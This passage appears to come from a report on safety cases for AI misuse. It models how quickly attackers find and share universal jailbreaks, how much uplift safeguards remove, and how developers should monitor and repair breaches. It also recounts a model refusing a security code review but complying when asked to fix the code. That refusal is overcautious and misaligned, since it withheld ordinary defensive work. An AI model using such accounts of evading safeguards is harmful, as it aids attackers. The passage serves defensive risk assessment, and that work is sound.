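For misuse, the second condition is the doubtful one. Ordinary users send queries more or less as they think of them, while an attacker looks for the extremes. The alternative is to search for bad behaviour during testing, which Jones and colleagues criticise because it can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss cases by searching in the wrong place. The worry about rarity is reasonable for accidents but much weaker for attacks, because an attacker may be looking for a query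 that no ordinary user would type, and can send it repeatedly once they find it.

The method therefore suits careless users, and opportunists who ask for harmful help and give up when the model refuses. It could also give a minimum estimate for deliberate attackers, who should do at least as well as people who aren't trying.

### Many people searching

Testing hours and attacking hours also differ because many people search for jailbreaks at once after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* warns that new evasion methods will emerge during deployment and more people will try them. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share jailbreaks need not intend harm. They may be curious or want recognition.

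Suppose one searcher would need 10,000 hours on average, or about five and a half years of full-time work, to find a universal jailbreak. If 500 people search independently, each with the same constant chance of success per hour, the first find still takes 10,000 hours of total effort on average, but that is only 20 hours per person. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them will find a jailbreak within 60 hours of searching each.

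A red team is usually much smaller. Ten testers working eight hours a day would take an average of 125 working days, or about six months, to find the same jailbreak. The 500 outsiders, each spending an hour a day, would take an average of 20 days. If both groups started on the same date, the outsiders would find it first 86% of the time (500 / 580). A developer can improve these odds by testing well before release, or by paying outsiders to report what they find.

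The 20-hour figure depends on the searchers being independent. If they all begin with the same well-known methods, they waste much of their effort repeating each other's work, and the first find takes longer. It also takes longer if everyone needs a hundred hours to learn how the system behaves. But people who share partial results may be faster than the formula suggests. In the contest reported by Nasr and colleagues, the participants together beat scenarios that the best individual could not, which fits the general pattern.

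Whether the finder of a jailbreak publishes it matters more than exactly how long it took to find. Publication cuts the time everyone else needs from thousands of hours to a few minutes. An AI developer should therefore estimate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out, as smart-card evaluators do. It should assume that a novice only has to carry out the attack, unless it has evidence that the people who find jailbreaks keep them private.

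### Assuming a breach

Even a very good test result is compatible with many successful attacks, so a developer can assume that somebody will find a universal jailbreak. It can then estimate how much harm would follow before it restored the safeguards or restricted access.

Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to bound the risk from attackers who adapt. Novices start trying to misuse the model at random times, and at a chosen moment every safeguard stops working. The risk then rises as attempts already under way speed up and new ones start with full help from the model. With the paper's illustrative figures, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that can correct the problem within a month has two months to spare. The bound doesn't depend on knowing what the jailbreak will be.

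The harm from a public jailbreak depends on how many people respond to the news. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, which seems optimistic. The novices in the earlier table of screening rules made 50 attempts a year. The unprotected model raised each attempt's chance of success by at most three percentage points, and each success caused ten units of harm. If an attempt lasts three months, a one-month breach overlaps with about 17 attempts and adds at most five units of harm. If publicity brings ten times as many new attempts during that month, the breach overlaps with about 54 attempts and adds at most 16 units, which is more than the 15 units the model could add in an ordinary year with no safeguards.

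Repairing a breach also doesn't take back the answers the model has already given. The example case assumes that a novice can use at most a fixed number of answers a day, which its experts put at three. This is plausible for practical work in which each question depends on how the last step went. It is much less plausible when the answers are code or a complete set of instructions, which someone could collect in an afternoon and use months later. In those cases the developer should count everyone who could get the material during the breach, including people who use it after the repair.

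Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit harms someone can cause within days, and they leave these as an open problem. A developer whose safety case covers such harms has to rely more on the other bounds. It could also withhold the relevant ability from the public service, so that a breach there would expose less.

### Can anyone bound an inventive attacker?

Critics of these methods can argue that an inventive attacker will find something no tester thought of, so any figure for attackers' success is a guess. Past results give this objection a good deal of support. Published defences have repeatedly failed under serious attack, and the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested.

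The usual reply is that a safety case needs to bound only the attacker's effort and time. Finding new attacks takes work, attackers have limited money and patience, and the developer controls how long a broken safeguard stays in service. On this view, a safeguard can be breakable if breaking it takes longer than the developer needs to notice the attempt and stop it.

This reply is right about time and partly right about effort. A developer can define the attacker's budget, as with the novice with $30,000, and defend that choice with evidence about who attempts the harm, but it can't define the resources a successful attack requires. When a red team breaks in after seven hours, the developer learns that an attack requires at most seven hours of expert work, since a cleverer person might need only one. When a red team fails, the developer learns only that those testers, using the methods they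 knew, would probably have needed more than they spent. The attacker's inventiveness, which the reply was supposed to remove, therefore remains as uncertainty about the resources required.

Security researchers have traditionally demanded more. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only when that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of ordinary chips could beat in a day doesn't meet their standard, and neither would any current safeguard against misuse. A lower standard is reasonable for a safety case that covers only novices, because needing a day on a cluster may be enough to put off most of them. But the safety case has to treat this protection as a delay that ends for everybody when the first successful attacker publishes the method.

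Some designs avoid the problem of adaptive attackers by making an attack irrelevant. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences in which an AI agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material. Hidden instructions can't change a fixed plan, so the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. These defences work only for a limited set of tasks, and they protect users from outsiders but don't stop a user who wants to cause harm. A developer who can do something similar, such as leaving a dangerous tool out of the public service, has a much firmer bound than any red team could provide.

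For everything else, the developer should let as little as possible depend on the price of an attack. The part of a covered range that deals with adaptation might read:

> The case covers individuals with up to $30,000 and six months, who may use any method, including a jailbreak they buy or find online. It assumes that one universal jailbreak becomes public each year and works for a month, during which ten times the usual number of people start an attempt. A red team with the same budget and a full description of the safeguards found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours. The longest continuous effort by one tester was 200 hours.

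A reviewer could dispute each of these figures separately. The assumption of one public jailbreak a year is the easiest to challenge, because 3,000 hours of testing without one would be consistent with a hundred jailbreaks if attackers spend 100,000 hours searching. The developer would need other evidence for it, such as how often people have jailbroken its earlier models, and should show how the total changes if the true number is five.

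## Calculating how the choice of range changes the risk

A red team can find that a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, but not how much harm those seven hours prevent. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with an uplift model. Uplift is the increase in expected harm caused by an AI system's availability, compared with a world without it. The model measures safeguards by the time they take from an attacker, since every hour spent getting past them is an hour not spent on the harmful project. It covers one type of actor at a time, so the total depends on which actors the developer includes.

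### The inputs and the equations

The uplift model has five inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts a year
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of time *t* that people are willing to spend on an attempt
- *p*(*t*), the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds
- *D*, the expected damage per success
- *E*(*r*), the evasion cost, meaning the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for *r* requests

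The risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. The average gives more weight to the lengths of attempt that are more common:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates the risk with each of three success curves: *n*(*t*) if the AI system doesn't exist, *u*(*t*) if attackers have it without safeguards, and *s*(*t*) if they have it with safeguards. The uplift is the risk with *s* minus the risk with *n*.

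Equation 2 in the May 2025 version of the paper, which gives the risk without AI, contains the unprotected curve *u* where it should have *n*. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper defines a separate no-AI curve just before the equation. A developer who used the printed formula would subtract the risk of the unprotected system from that of the protected one. The result would be negative whenever the safeguards reduced the risk at all, and every safety case would pass.

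### Evasion cost as lost time

Each red team member produces a curve that relates time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected system). The developer adds time for account bans, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the range of the test.

A developer may need to know how many answers an attacker needs to tell which of two systems is safer. Suppose one system has a universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find, after which each request takes ten minutes. Another has no universal jailbreak, but each request takes five hours of fresh effort. An attacker with 100 requests would need about 57 hours on the first system and 500 on the second. With five requests, the attacker would need about 41 hours on the first and only 25 on the second.

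The last equation uses the evasion cost to stretch the unprotected curve. If an attacker with the unprotected system makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*).

An attacker facing safeguards makes the same progress as one without them, but takes longer. Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day without safeguards, and evading safeguards adds a third of a day per request. Thirty days of unprotected work involves 90 requests, so the safeguards add 30 days. The attacker therefore needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success they would have had in 30 without safeguards.

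The equation needs a lower limit that Clymer and colleagues don't include. With strong enough safeguards, the stretched curve falls below the no-AI curve, which implies that attackers would keep using an AI system that only slowed them down. Attackers can use books and search engines instead, so the developer should replace *s*(*t*) with *n*(*t*) wherever *s*(*t*) is lower. Otherwise the calculated uplift from some actors could be negative, and the developer could use it to offset real uplift from others.

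### Novices alone

Suppose novices with less than $30,000 make ten attempts a year to cause some harm, and the safeguards double the time they need. These figures are invented.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 4 | 1% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 200 days | 1 | 4% | 10% | 4.5% |
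| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.09** | **0.31** | **0.132** |

The unprotected system adds 0.22 expected successes a year (0.31 − 0.09), and the protected one adds 0.042 (0.132 − 0.09). The safeguards therefore remove 81% of the uplift. If the developer's threshold is 0.05 added successes a year, the case passes.

Three-quarters of the remaining uplift comes from the 90-day attempts. The 30-day attempts are too short for the AI to help much once the safeguards have taken half the time, and there is only one 200-day attempt a year. The estimate of how many people persist for about three months therefore deserves more scrutiny than the estimates for 30 and 200 days.

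The result also depends on whether the delay is fixed or grows with the length of the attempt. Suppose a novice spends 20 days finding a universal jailbreak and then has free use of the system. For every attempt longer than 40 days, this takes away less time than doubling does. If we interpolate linearly between the example's points on the unprotected curve, the uplift is about 0.13, three times as much as with doubling. A novice who stops after 30 days gains nothing, but one who works for 200 days loses only a tenth of that time.

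Averaging the evasion cost over different people can also mislead. Suppose half of the novices find a ready-made jailbreak online and lose no time, while the other half take three times as long. On average, novices still need twice the time. But those who find the jailbreak get the full benefit of the unprotected system and the others do no better than without AI, so the uplift is 0.11, half the unprotected figure. A developer who averages the evasion costs before calculating the uplift would report 0.042. Clymer and colleagues define the evasion cost as a random variable, so their method can handle this variation if the developer calculates the uplift for each evasion cost and then averages the results.

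### Adding one group

A wider range might also include a small organised group that makes one attempt a year. Its chance of success is 10% without AI, 30% with the unprotected system and 28% with safeguards. The safeguards make little difference because the group can pay people to find jailbreaks.

The group adds 0.18 expected successes a year (0.28 − 0.10), which brings the total uplift to 0.222. It makes only one of the 11 attempts but accounts for 81% of the uplift. The total is more than four times the threshold, so the case now fails, although nothing about the AI system or its safeguards has changed. The safeguards also look much less effective, because they remove 47% of the unprotected uplift from both types of actor combined, compared with 81% for novices alone.

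The developer might respond by strengthening the safeguards or by arguing that such groups are rare. The next table gives the total uplift as each of these inputs varies, with the group's chances of success fixed and the lower limit applied to the novices.

| Group attempts | Safeguards multiply novices' time by 1.5 | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0 |
| One every ten years | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.018 |
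| One every two years | 0.19 | 0.132 | 0.09 |
| One a year | 0.28 | 0.222 | 0.18 |

The number of group attempts matters more. With one group attempt a year, even safeguards that made the AI useless to novices would leave the total at 0.18. Halving the number of group attempts would cut the total by 0.09, over twice as much as eliminating the novices' uplift. To pass without changing the number of attempts, the developer would have to hold the group's chance of success to 10.8%, almost what it was without AI.

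If the developer would rather exclude the group as unlikely to try, it can calculate how rare attempts must be. After counting the novices, it can accept only 0.008 more successes a year, which allows about one group attempt every 22 years. The historical record alone could hardly establish a rate that low. By the rule for clean test results, the developer would need about 68 years without an attempt to be 95% confident, and conditions during those years would have to resemble today's.

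The example also assumes that every success does the same damage. If a success by the group did ten times as much damage as one by a novice, the group's uplift would be equivalent to 1.8 novice successes a year, and the case could pass only if the group tried less than once every 200 years.

### Which assumptions are conservative

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". An assumption is conservative if it makes the estimated risk too high rather than too low. Several of the six are not conservative as written.

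They assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, which may stop being true as AI systems speed up the work.

They also assume a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly. This is the least safe of the six assumptions, because an AI system may attract people who would otherwise not have tried. All of these people's chance of success counts as uplift, including the part they would have had without AI. In the novice example, just 6% more attempts would push the uplift over the threshold. If attempts doubled, the uplift would be 0.174, about four times the original figure. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) assumes that sufficiently capable AI doubles the share of people with a science or engineering degree who would attempt a lone attack in a given year.

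The third assumption, that attempts are independent, does not affect the expected number of successes as long as each attempt's chance of success is estimated correctly. But novices who share methods raise one another's chances, and successes that come in clusters may overwhelm the police or hospitals in a bad year.

The fourth is that the AI system affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This is conservative in that it ignores any reduction in risk from the developer reporting attackers to the police, but it also ignores ways the AI system could increase risk. AI could help an attacker choose a more damaging plan, and if that increased the damage per success by 20%, the novices' uplift would rise from 0.042 to the equivalent of 0.068. It could also keep people from giving up by making the work seem to be going well. If that made two of the 30-day attempts last 90 days,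 the uplift would be 0.072. Either change alone would make the case fail.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. None of these four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase in risk across nine kinds of cyberattack. The figures came mostly from a language model simulating experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, an uplift model in which only time changes could leave out much of the help AI gives a cyberattacker.

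The fifth assumption is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected system. A sensible attacker would instead use the AI for whatever it answers readily and look elsewhere for the rest. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the red team start with the easiest requests. That lowers the estimated effort of evasion, but it doesn't account for what the attacker can learn from other sources.

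The last assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend a number high enough to be an upper bound, to keep the case conservative. A higher number does make the red-team test more conservative, because the developer patches a discovered jailbreak after that many successful requests, so the testers have more time to use it. But it makes the equation for lost time less conservative, because more requests mean more time spent evading the safeguards. Suppose the developer assumes three requests a day, with a third of a day spent on evasion for each, but novices need only one to make the same progress. The safeguards then add a third to the time instead of doubling it, and the uplift is about 0.13 instead of 0.042. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation with a low number.

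Clymer and colleagues warn that their model is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think using it is generally better than having no model, but advise caution when a safety case is highly sensitive to the model's details. A case that passes at 0.042 and fails after a 6% rise in attempts is that sensitive. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to develop the method, describes it as one way to connect safeguard tests to decisions, and expects developers to adapt it.

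### Measuring the success curves

Most inputs in the example safety case come from expert judgement, and the success curves are the easiest of these to replace with measurements. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should directly measure how much a model helps people beyond what conventional tools allow. Researchers can do this by randomly assigning people to use either an AI system or only the internet, then comparing how they perform on the same harmless tasks.

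*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial in a physical laboratory of whether language models help novices with biology tasks. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

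Experts had expected language models to help more. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the success rates, and the median answers were 27% with language models and 12% without. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%. Forecasters with a good record on other questions did best, at 16% and 8%, but they still expected language models to double the success rate. A developer that had used any of these forecasts would have overestimated the uplift. Overestimating is the safer error, but experts could as easily underestimate the uplift for a newer model or a different harm.

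The trial doesn't rule out an uplift of six or seven percentage points, because its percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other. In the novice example, the unprotected system raises the success rate of a 90-day attempt from 1% to 4%. A trial would need roughly 420 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also suggests that participants may have lacked the skill to get the most from the models. In exploratory analyses, those with language models started tasks more readily and got further through them, though they didn't finish more often. This suggests that AI may affect how much time people are willing to spend.

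Uplift depends heavily on the type of task, so each stage of a harm pathway needs its own measurement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A developer could greatly overestimate uplift by applying this ratio to a harm that requires laboratory work, or miss most of the uplift by applying the laboratory result to a harm carried out entirely by computer.

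Developers could get more from these trials by recording when each participant finishes, since a pass rate after eight weeks gives only one point on the success curve. They also need to date every result, because both trials tested models that have since been overtaken, and the results may be too low for current models.

### Estimating how many people will try

No trial can measure how many attempts people will make or how long they will spend on them. Righetti estimates how many there will be, within a very wide range, from case studies of past attacks, comparable events in other fields and a survey of experts and forecasters. For an AI system that teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning, with no mitigations, he puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at about 1% (90% interval 0.15% to 13%). Without that help, the estimate is 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%). He covers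 only individuals and very small groups, and says other threats need separate analysis.

Surveying more people doesn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. These figures are of the same order of magnitude as Righetti's, but the poor forecasts of the laboratory trial's results suggest that the agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

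Cyberattacks provide more incidents to count, but Murray and colleagues found the records incomplete, because attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. The nine experts in their study also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about probabilities. The result in the example with the group therefore depends on the inputs that experts find hardest to estimate.

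A developer can carry this uncertainty through to the risk estimate instead of choosing one figure for each input. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fits a distribution to each expert's range of plausible values, then repeatedly draws values at random and recalculates the risk, which produces a spread of possible totals.

The developer must then decide which value in the spread to compare with the threshold. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that no organised group is interested in the harm, and a 20% chance that one makes an attempt every year. The most likely uplift, which is also the median, is 0.042, which passes. The expected uplift is 0.078 (0.042 + 0.2 × 0.18), which fails. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold on expected harm, so their case should use the expected uplift. A developer that reported the median would in effect remove the group from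 the range, even though it had listed the group as an actor.

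## Keeping the range current after release

The range of misuse a safety case covers is based on the attackers, their tools and the model as they were on one date, and all of these change after release. Many more people search for weaknesses, and some publish what they find. Attack tools get cheaper. The developer connects the model to new things, such as a web browser or users' files. Rival models can narrow the range if they provide the same help, because the first model then adds less harm. They can also widen it. If novices can learn the early stages of a harm pathway from a rival model, more of them will reach the stage where the first model makes a difference.

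The AI Security Institute suggests that developers plan "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time. To know when maintenance is due, developers have to notice when an assumption behind the range fails.

### Giving each assumption a warning sign

For each assumption, the writer should record an observable sign of failure, a person who watches for it, and an action with a deadline. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a related requirement that signatories state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold.

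The entries for an invented hosted service might look like this:

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Who watches | Action and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak is public | One appears on a forum, on a black market or in a bounty report | Head of safeguards | Restrict the affected subjects within 24 hours and repair the safeguards within 30 days |
| A jailbreak costs more than a novice's $30,000 | A monthly test with the latest tools succeeds for less | Red team leader | Strengthen the safeguards or recalculate the risk within 14 days |
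| Novices make about ten attempts a year | Investigators count 16 or more in 12 months | Head of investigations | Recalculate the risk within seven days |
| The model can't act on outside systems | A product team asks to add a connection | Safety reviewer | Hold the launch until the red team has tested it |
| Novices can't learn the early stages from other models | A rival model passes the developer's test for those stages | Threat analyst | Raise the novices' assumed skill and recalculate within 30 days |

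The people who watch for misuse need the authority to act, and shouldn't lose a bonus if a launch is delayed. The Code suggests a similar separation at the top of the company, where the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development.

A safety case can fail because of a rise in misuse attempts that is too small to observe. In the novice example from the risk calculation, a 6% rise was enough to break the case. Nobody could detect that rise in ten attempts a year, because chance alone often moves the count by three in either direction. The count will reach 16 in about 5% of years if the true average is ten, and in 84% of years if the average doubles to 20. An alarm set at 16 would usually catch a doubling, but perhaps only after many months, and only if investigators recognised nearly every attempt. The developer should leave enough margin at release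 for the case to survive a doubling.

### How long the developer has to repair its safeguards

If a universal jailbreak becomes public, the deadline for repair depends on how fast the risk grows. Clymer and colleagues estimate this by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards.

The program tracks each novice's chance of success from day to day. Before the jailbreak, this chance follows the curve for the protected system. On the day of the jailbreak, the program finds the point on the unprotected curve with the same chance of success, and the novice continues along that curve from there.

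Suppose the safeguards double the time novices need, as in the earlier example. A novice 60 days into a 90-day attempt has made as much progress as they would have made in 30 days with the unprotected system. After the jailbreak, the last 30 days count in full. The novice finishes with 60 days' worth of progress instead of 45, and the chance of success rises from about 1.8% to 2.5%. Someone who starts a 90-day attempt after the jailbreak has a 4% chance.

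The risk climbs gradually because people who finish soon after the jailbreak did most of their work without it, so a one-month repair fits within the three months in Clymer and colleagues' example. They also recommend that developers practise their response before release. Anyone who reuses the pseudo-code should check its last step, which appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak and would overstate the risk.

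The three-month figure depends on how far below its threshold a case starts. In the novice example, the rate of added successes would cross the threshold of 0.05 a year within four days, because it starts at 0.042. It would reach about 0.11 after one month and 0.19 after three.

The developer could instead apply the threshold to the year's total. A one-month breach would add about 0.015 successes, including those of novices who finish after the repair using progress they made during the breach. That would bring the total to 0.057, which is still above the threshold. The total would stay within the threshold only if breaches lasted no more than about 16 days a year.

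The three months in Clymer and colleagues' argument begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month for repair begins when the developer identifies the risk, so the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. One of the misconfigured tests of 2026 went unnoticed for about three months. How long the developer keeps records also matters. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires customer data for its Claude Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can research jailbreaks. If it then deletes the data, it would have only half the records of a breach it discovered after 60 days.

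The reassuring result does not hold for harms that take only days to carry out. If an attempt takes five days, everyone who finishes after the fifth day of the breach has had the unprotected system for the whole attempt. If the repair takes a month, the risk reaches its maximum on day five and stays there for the remaining 25 days.

It also fails when an attacker can collect a few answers at once and use them after the repair. In the simulation, the model's help arrives gradually over the whole attempt, so the repair would appear to cut this attacker off when it doesn't. For both kinds of harm, the developer needs to restrict access within hours and repair the safeguards afterwards.

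### When a safety case expires

Prompting methods and supporting software may improve a little each month without setting off an alarm, until the model can do things that nobody tested. Buhl and colleagues cover this with the one-year allowance in their sketch. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

The allowance also includes further training that uses "over 10%" of the computation used for the original training. This wording sets no upper limit, so a workable rule would say "up to 10%". For the invented model, which took 10²⁶ operations to train, that would allow up to 10²⁵ more.

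The year in this rule means the amount of improvement expected in a year, so if tools improve twice as fast as forecast, the allowance lasts six months. The developer needs to measure how much of the allowance is left. Suppose the model completes 40% of a set of test tasks at release, and the developer forecasts that a year of improvements in tools will raise this to 55%. The developer shows that the safety case still holds at 55%, then repeats the test every month with the best new tools. The case expires when the score reaches 55%.

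A fixed date is still useful as a backstop, because a developer that stops testing will never see the score rise. The Code combines both approaches by requiring signatories to reassess their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is no longer adequate. These grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model from another company.

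When a safety case expires, the developer no longer has a valid argument that the model is safe, though the expiry doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer should therefore start the new case early, perhaps when the score reaches 50%, and decide in advance which users keep access if the old case expires first.

### When an event falls outside the range

Sometimes an event shows that the range was wrong from the start, such as an attack by a group the developer had excluded. The developer should then restrict access, report the event and reopen the safety case.

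Restricting access is easier if the developer has prepared partial measures. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case where the developer lacked the measure it needed. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order.

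The suspension was quick. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison (2026), a software developer running a script to check the service, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Nineteen days fits within a one-month repair time, but Anthropic had only one narrow technique to block, and the date also depended on the government lifting its order.

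Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the event was serious. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a commercial model, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report and didn't consider the technique a bypass. Fable 5 had refused to review code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the code, which is ordinary defensive work. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. If they had agreed beforehand on which findings justify a suspension, they could have limited the dispute to whether the evidence met that standard.

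Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score can change over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell software flaw scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, but scores higher in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find it. Publication can also raise a score by making a jailbreak easier to obtain, so developers should rescore old findings regularly.

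Comparing a jailbreak to whatever else is available creates a problem when several companies' models give the same dangerous help, because each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak as adding no risk. California's SB 53 partly avoids this, because its exclusion for publicly accessible information doesn't apply when the only other source is another foundation model.

To reopen the case, the developer should find out why the range omitted the event and look for other exclusions with the same justification. If the developer excluded an organised group because it assumed the group had no interest in attacking, and that group then attacked, it should review every other exclusion based on motive. The developer can then recalculate the risk and issue a new, dated version of the case that explains the change.

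### Duties to update and report

In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on incident reporting, distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including recalls, were due to follow on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

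The Code sets deadlines that run from when a signatory learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

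Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

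These duties start too late for some of the warning signs in a safety case. Neither the Code's deadlines nor SB 53 clearly covers a universal jailbreak that has not yet caused harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer's own plan should require earlier reports. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, whether or not anyone has used them.

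### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these options. *Illusory Safety* (2025) points out that nobody can then recall the model or effectively restrict access to it. The developer also can't count attempts, and an expiry rule becomes less effective because people will keep using the model even if its new safety case fails.

In the novice example, the unprotected system adds 0.22 successes a year, or 1.1 over five years of use. A hosted version breached for one month every year would add about 0.29 over the same period. The comparison assumes that attackers remove the open model's refusals and that nothing else changes, although better tools would probably increase the harm. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

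The range for an open model therefore has to be wider from the start. The developer should assume that attackers have no safeguards to overcome, and should include anyone who can run the model or pay someone else to. The range should also cover fine-tuning and better tools for as long as people are likely to use the model, which may be many years. The developer therefore needs an inability argument that allows for much more improvement than the one year's worth in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

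Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it. The Code's examples of safety measures include withholding the weights at first, so a developer could host the model for a year and study how people try to misuse it before deciding whether to publish. This evidence is limited because people who gave up when the hosted model refused might succeed with an open copy. If the developer publishes the weights and an assumption later proves wrong, it can still warn likely targets and help them strengthen their defences.

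## Reviewing a stated range, with developers' published examples

A reviewer usually has to piece together the covered range from several documents. A policy may name the attackers, a risk report may list the exclusions, and a system card (the document that accompanies a new model) may describe the tests. The reviewer then has to check whether the tests support the claimed range.

Anthropic is the easiest developer to review because it has published detailed accounts of its mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's faults are therefore easier to see than its competitors', but they aren't necessarily worse.

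### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that automates research, and one for AI systems that might commit sabotage. For each threshold, the policy gives Anthropic's own plan and a more ambitious standard for the industry. The table shows the industry standard for the three thresholds that involve misuse.

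| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the model would help at the threshold | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Not defined by attacker |
| Attackers the safety argument must cover | Individuals and relatively small teams | Threat actors, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive |
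| Harm | Catastrophic damage from a chemical or biological weapon | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Any catastrophic harm |
| Routes | Products and stolen weights | Products, and stolen or modified weights | Products, stolen or modified weights, and internal tools |
| Abnormal states | None stated | Unauthorised changes to the model | Unauthorised changes to the model, and internal tools with fewer restrictions |
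| Excluded or unsaid | Insiders not mentioned; only opportunistic theft of weights | Insiders not mentioned; security may disregard actors bound by a credible safety regime | Security may disregard actors bound by a credible safety regime |

The entries in the first column don't match, because the threshold describes people by their skill and the safety argument by their number. Four people, one of them a trained virologist, are a "relatively small team", so the argument should cover them. But a developer that built its tests around the threshold would recruit people with only basic training.

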